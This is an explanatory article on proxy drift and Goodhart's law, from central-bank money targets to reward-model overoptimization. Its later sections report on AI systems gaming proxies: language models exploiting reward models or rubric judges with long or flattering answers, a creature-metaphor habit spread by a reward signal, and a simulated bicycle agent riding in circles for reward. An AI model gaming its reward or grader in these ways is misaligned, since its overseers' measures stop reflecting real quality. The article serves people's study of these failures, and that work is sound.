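# Proxy drift: how subgoals that pass their tests can fail the goals they serve

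## Goals, subgoals and the tests between them

Proxy drift is the growing gap between success on a small goal that people can check and progress on the larger goal it is meant to serve. For example, a school's test scores can rise while its pupils learn less science, and a shoe factory can meet its quota while the town goes without shoes. The term is descriptive and has no standard definition in any field. Economists, social scientists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have all written about the problem, mostly under other names. The best known is Goodhart's law.

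A subgoal is a smaller goal that someone adopts for the sake of another, called the parent goal. *Instrumental*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, defines a subgoal as an event that someone tries to cause because it should help cause something else they want. Philosophers have older terms for this distinction, which also appear in Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*. People want an instrumental goal for the sake of other things and a terminal goal for its own sake. Getting into a car is normally an instrumental goal, while eating chocolate is a terminal goal for someone who likes chocolate.

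*Lost Purposes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on how people and institutions forget what they are doing things for, links goals and subgoals in a chain. Getting chocolate from the supermarket requires a car, getting into the car requires opening its door, and opening the door requires keys. Each step has value only because of the steps after it. If the supermarket has chocolate nine days in ten and nothing else can go wrong, opening the car door is worth nine tenths of a chocolate bar. If a neighbour mentions that the shelf is empty today, that value drops to zero and nobody who hears the news still opens the door, even though the keys still work.

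Instrumental values also can't simply be added together, as Arbital points out, because the sum may count the same good more than once. If the keys, the door and the drive are each credited with the chocolate bar they lead to, the total is three bars when there is only one. An organisation makes this mistake when it adds up the milestones its departments have passed and treats the total as progress.

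### The two links

A local test is a check, soon after the work and close to it, of whether someone has reached a subgoal. Say the driver pays an assistant to open the car door, and a sensor on the hinge counts the openings. Two links now connect the sensor to the chocolate:

local test passed → subgoal reached → parent goal advanced

The link between test and subgoal breaks if the sensor counts an opening while the door is shut. The link between subgoal and parent goal breaks if the door is open but no chocolate follows, because the shelf is empty or because nobody drives the car. A better sensor prevents only the false count, so the assistant can still pass every test when the shelf is empty and the driver gets no chocolate.

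Yudkowsky tells two stories about Soviet shoe factories, each showing a different link failing. One factory reported cut but unassembled leather as a "shoe", so the count went up although there were no shoes. Another beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. Those were shoes, and an inspector could have counted them correctly, but they did little to keep people's feet warm.

Most chains are longer than this. You open the door to drive and drive to shop, so each subgoal is also the parent goal of the step below it. Yudkowsky claims that every new link between an action and its consequence gives intention "one more chance to go astray", and that information and incentive are lost at each link. His main example is American schooling under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that put heavy weight on state tests. Politicians have to look busy to voters, and officials have to show progress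 this year. Committees that buy textbooks compare them by how many subjects they cover, so publishers cram subjects in. The committees for successive grades don't coordinate. Teachers get through less than a quarter of the book, and the next year's teacher starts again. The children, who are meant to learn, can't vote, pay or sit on the committees.

This is an argument from examples, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much each link loses. His example of the driver also suggests that a long chain isn't enough to make people lose sight of the goal. He thinks a person who makes a plan alone can follow its purpose through a dozen steps, and he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves. The trouble starts when different people are responsible for different links. Someone paid for every car door they open, because door openings are measurable, has no reason to care whether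 the driver arrives. A milder version can happen within one person. A swordfighting pupil may learn from a teacher when to parry but not why, and so may miss an exception to the rule.

### Why anyone splits a goal

Splitting a goal has obvious drawbacks, but large goals are very hard to pursue any other way, partly because there are so many possible plans to search. A plan with ten decisions and four options at each has 4¹⁰ possible versions, a little over a million. Splitting it into two halves with a test between them leaves 4⁵ + 4⁵, or 2,048, half-plans to check. Testing every decision separately leaves only 40 options to check. This saving assumes that the best choice in one part doesn't depend on the choices in another. Where that's false, a plan can be poor even if every part looks good.

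The other reason is that the final result comes late. If the driver learned nothing until the chocolate did or didn't appear, a failure wouldn't show which step to fix. Local tests locate the fault while someone can still fix it. Organisations also have to pay and promote people before the distant results are in. They "can only reward today what is measurable today", as Yudkowsky puts it, or what they can write into a contract. A school system can't wait fifteen years to see how its pupils do at work before deciding whom to reward, so it rewards something it can measure sooner and hopes that this goes along with later success at work.

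A proxy is anything that people measure or pursue instead of what they want, because the two usually go together. A test score can be a proxy for learning, and a subgoal can be a proxy for the parent goal even if nobody measures it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Central banks also use proxies. The Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* describes the money supply as "an intermediate target" for controlling inflation, which makes it a subgoal in the sense above. Goodhart's law came out of an earlier attempt to control the money supply.

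Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, studied how much money people and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates, as he recalls in a memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). The relationship looked stable. The Bank concluded that if interest rates reliably moved the amount of money, the authorities could drop the direct limits on bank lending they had kept more or less continuously since 1939. They made the change in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his conference paper, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

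In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (which includes deposits that earn interest) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, even though rates reached 13% in the autumn of 1973. The equation for broad money had failed within a couple of years, while the equation for M1, a narrower measure, kept working. Goodhart noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the central bank's preferred indicator. He based what he calls "a jocular footnote" on this pattern, for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original version, in which a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control.

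Goodhart's law began as a remark about governments and statistical relationships, not employees or exam results. The original case also doesn't fit the slogan neatly. Broad money surged and fell back before inflation did the same, and British monetarists took this as proof that broad money was the measure to watch. The relationship that was supposed to let the Bank control money through interest rates had collapsed, but the link between money and inflation, the parent goal, may have held up better.

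Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives a simpler illustration. Sales of wedding rings in April correlate with weddings in June and with births a year or so later. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the births continue. The government has achieved its subgoal of fewer ring sales but not its parent goal of fewer births. Steele quotes Goodhart's explanation that past relationships depended on the policy of the time, and nobody can guarantee they will hold once the policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasting in the same decade, but his version is a bit more hopeful because it allows for models that include how people will react to a new policy.

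The best-known version came later, in anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability the year before. She was discussing examinations, where the more everyone expects an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another. Her sentence is shorter and much broader than Goodhart's. It doesn't mention government or statistics, and it omits the cautious "tend to".

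The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a related conclusion while writing about the evaluation of public programmes in the United States. Campbell's law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), states that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

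Campbell's evidence includes a comparison from Chicago. People there trusted the census figures and suspected the votes, even though the voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Another example comes from police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. The pressure distorted sentencing as well as the clearance rate. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal, so it shows that the corruption happens but not how often.

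Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell arguably had the idea behind Goodhart's law before Goodhart did, and that wider use has perhaps made the term ambiguous. *Goodhart’s Law*, from FORRT's glossary for researchers, defines it as the observation that measuring something changes how people behave, which is neither Goodhart's claim nor quite Strathern's. Cat Hicks, in a remark in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, thinks that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell's law. The term is more useful in its narrower sense, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

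Proxy drift is a wider idea than either law. Both laws are about measures and what happens when people act on them, but the gap between a subgoal and its parent goal can grow without any measure, because the world changes. Only a growing gap counts as proxy drift, so a test that never had anything to do with the goal doesn't qualify. The gap may widen over time, as people push harder on the proxy, or as the chain of subgoals gets longer.

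### Honest drift and gaming

Only some of these failures involve cheating. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors brought teaching machines into schools and were paid according to the gains in pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. This is gaming, in which someone knows that doing well on the test no longer means meeting the goal, and works for the test anyway.

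In honest drift, nobody is trying to fool anyone. The couples who marry without rings aren't trying to defeat a population policy. Goodhart attributes much of his equation's failure to the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. Some well-placed borrowers could arguably take out a loan, put the money straight back into a bank and make a profit. That inflated the figures, but the borrowers wanted the profit and probably weren't thinking about the Bank of England's statistics. Honest drift can also occur between a test and its subgoal. Many scientific journals accept a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. An honest team that studies a useless drug will still pass that test about one time in twenty.

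The difference matters because inspections and penalties can reduce gaming but do nothing about an empty shelf. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) therefore treats choosing metrics closer to the true goal as a separate problem.

In practice the border is blurry. The Texarkana contractors argued that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, and that they had delivered them. Most people found this scandalous. But Campbell reports that people were still debating whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests, and a teacher who does that may sincerely believe it helps the pupils learn.

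### How the links break

At least five things can break the links, and real cases often involve more than one.

- People select for a high score on an imperfect measure, and the score rises faster than the thing they wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this into four variants of Goodhart's law.
- Subgoals interfere with one another, so that each succeeds and the whole doesn't.
- Errors too small to fail any single test accumulate over many steps.
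- A means turns into an end, which sociologists call goal displacement.
- The consequences that matter arrive too late for any test to catch them.

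## Why selecting for a measure weakens its tie to the goal

If a test goes along with a subgoal, and the subgoal goes along with the parent goal, it seems to follow that the test goes along with the parent goal. It doesn't have to. Statisticians describe how closely two quantities rise and fall together with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Call the correlation between test and subgoal r₁, and the correlation between subgoal and parent goal r₂. The lowest possible correlation between the test and the parent goal is then

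r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If a test correlates at 0.9 with its subgoal, and the subgoal correlates at 0.9 with the parent goal, then the test and the parent goal must correlate at 0.62 or better (0.81 − 0.19). If both correlations are 0.6, the minimum falls to −0.28 (0.36 − 0.64). A higher test score can then go with less progress on the parent goal, even though each correlation looks respectable on its own.

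In an invented school, pupils differ in how much they drill and in how curious they are, and the two are unrelated. The test measures only drill. Grades depend on both drill and curiosity, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Later success in science also depends on both, with weights of −0.28 for drill and 0.96 for curiosity. The weight for drill is negative because heavy drilling puts some pupils off the subject. The test correlates with grades at 0.6, and grades correlate with later success at 0.6. But the test correlates with later success at −0.28, because it measures drill and not the curiosity that helps pupils later.

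That is the worst case. If the errors in the two links are uncorrelated, the correlations multiply, which gives 0.81 and 0.36. But r₁ and r₂ alone don't show which case applies. They guarantee a positive correlation from end to end only if r₁² + r₂² is more than 1, so two equal links both have to be above about 0.71. The worst case is lower for longer chains. Three links of 0.9 can leave a correlation as low as 0.22, and four can leave one as low as −0.23. Checking every link separately, whether in a school or in a medical trial that uses blood pressure as a stand-in for strokes, therefore doesn't test the correlation from end to end.

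These correlations describe the options before anyone uses the test to choose among them. Choosing changes the correlations too.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant call the goal G and the measure M, and imagine someone who keeps only the options whose M is above some threshold. Their four variants are different reasons why a high M may then bring less G than expected.

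In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. A very high score usually requires both a good option and favorable noise, so the goal value is usually lower than the score. Suppose the noise is independent of the goal and both have the same distribution, with an average of zero. Then the goal and the noise contribute equally to a score on average, so an option that scores m has an expected goal value of m/2.

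Suppose a company hires the top scorer out of 100 applicants. Each score is ability plus noise, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's score will be about 3.5 and their ability about 1.8. If the company could select on ability directly, it would get 2.5. With 10,000 applicants, the winner's score rises to about 5.4 and their ability to 2.7. This is proxy drift, because the gap between score and ability has grown from 1.8 to 2.7. The company still gains by considering more applicants, and it goes wrong only if it takes the score as a true measure of the winner's ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because no inexact measure can avoid it.

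The error that comes with any imperfect correlation may not deserve Goodhart's name. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, uses the example of height and basketball. Height is an imperfect guide to ability, and the best player may be only 6′3″. But if seven-foot players are still better on average than players of 6′3″, height is still a good measure and no statistical regularity has collapsed. The post would reserve the term for failures beyond this ordinary error. It concedes that the correlation usually falls within a selected group, and that people may not expect to lose so much at the extremes. Manheim replied that in later work he accepts some of the post's points and addresses others. The objection seems historically right, since the Bank of England's equation failed outright rather than merely overestimating. Manheim and Garrabrant also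 note that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

In extremal Goodhart, the tie between measure and goal can break down because extreme values of the measure may occur only in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk, so a line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary basketball players would have been useless for predicting his ability. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. Sometimes people fit too simple a formula to a narrow range of data, and the terms they left out become important outside that range. Sometimes the formula is right where they fitted it, but the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, wind speed rises with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. An instrument may also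 read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed to measure.

Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the world rather than choosing among existing options. A planner with accurate data and an accurate model of a windy valley may fill it with windmills, which slow the wind. A teacher who changes the marks in the register raises M without improving G. Training pupils in exam technique may raise their scores on two different tests, but one test will probably then predict the other less well, because technique used to account for part of the match between them. The government that restricted wedding rings to reduce births also made a causal mistake. Goodhart's own case arguably fits this category best, because the Bank's new rules changed how banks competed for deposits.

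Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different goals. The usual example is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical. In the story, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more cobras than before. The contractors in Texarkana who taught the answers to the final test are another example.

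An agent can also game a measure more subtly, without faking anything. Suppose the regulator's measure is M = G + X, where X is unrelated to the goal and averages zero. An agent who knows this favours options for which X multiplied by the agent's own goal is large. Across all options this rule doesn't help the agent, because it favours what the agent wants when X is positive and the opposite when X is negative. But the regulator then keeps mainly options with a high X, and among those the rule favours what the agent wants. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* finds the adversarial category too broad to be very useful, and it does overlap with the other categories, since a cheating agent still has to exploit noise, extremes or causes.

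### When more pressure is harmless, useless or harmful

The company in the hiring example could keep gaining by raising its threshold, but this depended on the noise following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Many quantities, such as wealth, have heavier tails, meaning that values far from the average are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the effect of distribution tails. They also start from a measure that equals the goal plus an error, and mostly assume that the goal and the error are independent. They then keep only the top fraction of options by the measure and examine how the goal behaves as that fraction shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between measure and goal among the remaining options falls to about zero,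 and strong when it becomes negative.

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is limited to values between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, the goal rises with the threshold at first and then stops. Raising the threshold further selects only for larger errors, which does no harm but wastes effort.

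If the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the average goal value rises, peaks and then falls as the threshold rises. With a power law, if you know that an error is at least 10, you expect it to exceed 10 by some amount, and if you know that it is at least 20, you expect it to exceed 20 by twice that amount. Of two options that both clear a very high threshold, the worse one needed a larger error, so it probably overshot by more and has the higher score. Among the options that clear it, higher scores therefore go with worse options, and as the threshold keeps rising, the average goal value falls back to what choosing at random would give.

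For a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the original correlation between measure and goal. The limit is the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any social measure will reach. With normal errors, their rough rule for a correlation of 0.99 would allow selection down to about one option in fifty billion. The correlation people normally report is therefore a poor guide to how strictly they can select.

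The strict thresholds assume that the goal has a limited range. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the outcome depends on whether its tail is heavier than the error's. The measure remains excellent however hard you select if the goal has the heavier tail. If the error does, selection eventually does harm, though in one of the worked cases this starts only at about the top one in four million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error is not independent of the goal, and the expected goal falls without limit even though the errors average zero for every value of the goal. They do this by giving the worst options the errors with the heaviest tails.

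El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a toy simulation of a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its user likes. The measure's only error is in how much past recommendations shape the user's taste. Across 100,000 settings of the system, measure and goal correlate at 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest measure scores only 986 on the goal, while the best setting scores 56,539. They don't present this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that selecting the highest measure can be a terrible choice for the goal even when the two correlate decently.

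Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and classify outcomes by what happens to both the goal and the correlation. In their benign case, the correlation fades to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak case the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it approaches its minimum. A goal's fall back to its average because of an independent heavy-tailed error is called a strong Goodhart effect in the 2024 paper but a weak one in the 2025 paper.

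If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the result is benign even when they are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error. In the heavy-tailed case, Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the goal then falls to zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a given large error is then a stronger sign of a bad option. This is the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

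| Goal | Error | As selection tightens, the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | rises, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail, independent | keeps rising |
| Exponential | Power law, larger where the goal is low | falls towards its minimum |

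Observing the tail of the error requires knowing how well the most extreme options serve the goal, and anyone who knew that would hardly need the measure.

### What a measure leaves out

Selecting for a measure can do damage even when the measure has no noise. The measure may be perfectly accurate about what it covers but omit something that competes for the same resources.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that optimises a proxy covering only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lower bound. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the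 freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise its score, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. An even split would give 5 for each attribute and a total of 20. If no value can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, maximizing it gives about 7.1 for each of those two, zero for diversity and well-being, and a total of 14.1.

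Whether that is a loss depends on where the website started, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem doesn't quite settle it. The theorem uses a condition that Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls Compactness. It holds if, for any chosen level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that resources permit, ignoring the lower bounds, includes its own edges and doesn't extend forever in any direction. The theorem is that Compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level you like, provided that the lower bound of a missing attribute is low enough.

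Neth's objection concerns that last proviso, and a small example makes it clear. Suppose only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, and the value of the world is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible world has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty (y) is hard to measure, so someone maximises x alone. This leaves y at 0 and 2^x at 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25.

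Starting from (3, 3), with a total of 6, this is a loss of 1.75, although the total rises at first. There are spare resources at (3, 3), so happiness can rise to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, bringing the total to 6.58. After that, raising happiness lowers beauty at an increasing rate. At (4, 2) the total is back to 6, and the last quarter of a point of happiness removes both remaining points of beauty. The proxy was locally valid, meaning that near the starting point it rose together with the true value.

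Starting from (2, 2), with a total of 4, the same process ends at the same place and produces a gain of 0.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one ends in harm and the other in benefit. From (2, 2), the lower bound prevents a net loss, since beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also thinks Compactness is too restrictive in other cases, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail even when such a limit exists.

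Neth replaces it with two conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best possible state, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some missing feature is above its lower bound today, and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best possible world. This is true from both starting points. Neth calls the shortfall ideal proxy loss. In this example it is about 2.4, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 to find out the true value and maximise that instead. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

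Actual Balance nearly assumes the conclusion it is used to prove, and checking it requires some idea of the true value. But it turns a vague worry into a question people can often answer. A university department that counts publications can ask whether it would be worse off than now if its papers had no significance, however many it published, and the answer is usually yes. The results cover only the end point of the process, so they don't show how soon the harm begins. A department that puts only light pressure on the count may never reach that point, and one whose work is already poor may gain from the pressure.

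Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study very capable AI systems with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. They compare a robot that acts at random, which just falls over, with one that competently pursues an arbitrary objective and may rearrange the world in a way that suits its objective but not people. Under their conditions, making an objective safe for a sufficiently capable system would require an impractical amount of information about what people want, while the right limit on the system's capability would bring benefits and avoid catastrophe. As with Neth's results, these conclusions depend on whether the conditions hold, which no experiment has yet tested for systems that capable.

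### Overoptimising reward models

Language models made it possible to measure the peak directly. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for people's actual preferences. In a classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this proxy using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

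They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers with higher scores. Either way, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy's score went on rising. For best-of-n the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from what the model would have written anyway, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula has log d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

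Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model didn't overoptimise more. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

These curves also help distinguish some of the four variants. If regressional error were the only problem, with noise that is normal or has a small range, the expected gold score would have to keep rising with the proxy's score, as in the hiring example. It fell, so regressional error of this kind can't be the full explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, which they connect with β. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and then gives high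 scores to answers longer than anyone wants. They didn't expect the experiment to capture adversarial effects, because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The experiment also left out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

Later work has found the same pattern in many other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same form fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related effect in robots. The system scores several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest score, and the more candidates there are, the more often the chosen action's score is too high.

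But the true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible curves, in which the true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. The curve also depends on the method of selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds a rise and fall with ordinary best-of-n, but steady improvement when the system subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds a smaller benefit from retraining the reward model in rounds, which reduces overoptimisation but never eliminates it. The improvement starts to level off after three rounds.

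How much pressure a proxy can bear depends on how much its makers know about the goal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive, and largely confirm, that the achievable gain grows as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is now the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. If K is well below log M, developers are leaving gains on the table. If it is well above, they risk overoptimising. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Taken alone, the formula implies that five hundred times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%. The exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M without the square root fitted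 about equally well.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the tail results. They argue that strong Goodhart is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the favourable cases need narrow conditions, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore want a principled limit on optimisation. Their claim about the default is hard to accept as it stands, because the theorems show that the outcome depends on the tails, and ignorance about the tails isn't evidence that they are bad. Their claim about the breaking point is more convincing. The 2022 curve predicted results sixty times further out than the data behind it, but only because Gao and colleagues had a gold score to fit it to. Developers who train a model on real human preferences have no such score for the answers that matter most.

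The nearest substitute for measuring the goal directly is a better judge. Many developers now train models against a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model uses to grade each answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grade as the true reward plus bias plus noise, where the bias includes favoring long or flattering answers. Training can raise the bias instead of the true reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by grading the same answers with a stronger judge every 20 training steps. If one judge were always too generous by the same amount, the gap between the two judges' scores would stay constant. A widening gap therefore means the model is learning to satisfy the weaker judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models as the stronger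 judge and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Even this panel is a proxy. Its members match human graders about as well as human graders match one another.

A small bias in a reward signal can also affect what the public sees. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins and gremlins for no good reason, and use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal for good answers also happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company removed the signal and filtered the training data. By then it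 had started training GPT-5.5, and employees noticed the same habit as soon as they began testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

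## When local success adds up to overall success

Passing every local test sometimes guarantees the parent goal. Computer scientists and economists have worked out several conditions under which this happens, and each also shows what goes wrong when the condition is missing. The simplest case is a test that accounts for everything that comes later.

### A perfect value function

Thomas Dietterich describes a simulated taxi in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. Each action lowers the taxi's score by 1, and delivering the passenger raises it by 20. In one situation, or state, the taxi needs 1 move to reach the passenger, 1 action to pick them up, 7 moves to reach the destination and 1 action to put them down. The most it can still add to its score is therefore 20 − 10 = 10. The optimal value function, V*, gives this number for every state.

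A taxi that can look up V* doesn't need a plan. Before each action it adds the immediate reward to the value of the state it would end up in, and it takes the action with the highest sum. A good move costs 1 and leads to a state worth 11, for a sum of 10. A move one square in the wrong direction also costs 1 but leads to a state worth 9, for a sum of 8. In a world without chance,

V*(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of r + V*(s′)

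where s is the current state, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Some action always reaches this highest value, so the taxi never has to lose anything by looking only one step ahead. If chance plays a part, the same rule gives the best result on average.

Local success adds up to overall success only if there is a penalty for delay or a deadline. The driver who wants chocolate has the same nine-in-ten chance of getting it whether at home, in the car or in the supermarket car park. If the shop never closes and there is no penalty for delay, the driver can pass the test at every moment while circling the car park forever and never buying anything.

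Once that catch is dealt with, V* can't drift from the parent goal, because the parent goal defines it. But computing V* requires solving the whole problem, which is what splitting it was meant to avoid. In practice, people estimate V*, and the errors can build up over many steps.

### Paying for progress

An agent that earns a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards on the half of each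 circle that took it towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a bicycle moving along a row of four places with a goal at the end. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward raises the reward for that step to 2, while a step back still gives −1. A step forward and a step back then add up to 1, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If each step back also loses 3, the round trip adds up to −2, the same as without the bonus.

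Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove a general version of this repair. Give every state s a potential Φ(s), which is any number meant to reflect how promising the state is. For each move from s to s′, add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. The theorem is that adding this bonus does not change which policies (rules for choosing actions) are best.

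The proof depends on cancellation. The agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so over a run of n steps the bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ is the same whatever the agent does. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

The γ in the formula is easy to overlook, but without it the agent can gain reward by moving back and forth. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back. Without γ in the formula, it gains 3 and then loses 3, but the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 2.7, so each round trip yields 0.3. With γ, it gains 2.7 and then loses 3, which is again discounted to 2.7, so the round trip yields nothing.

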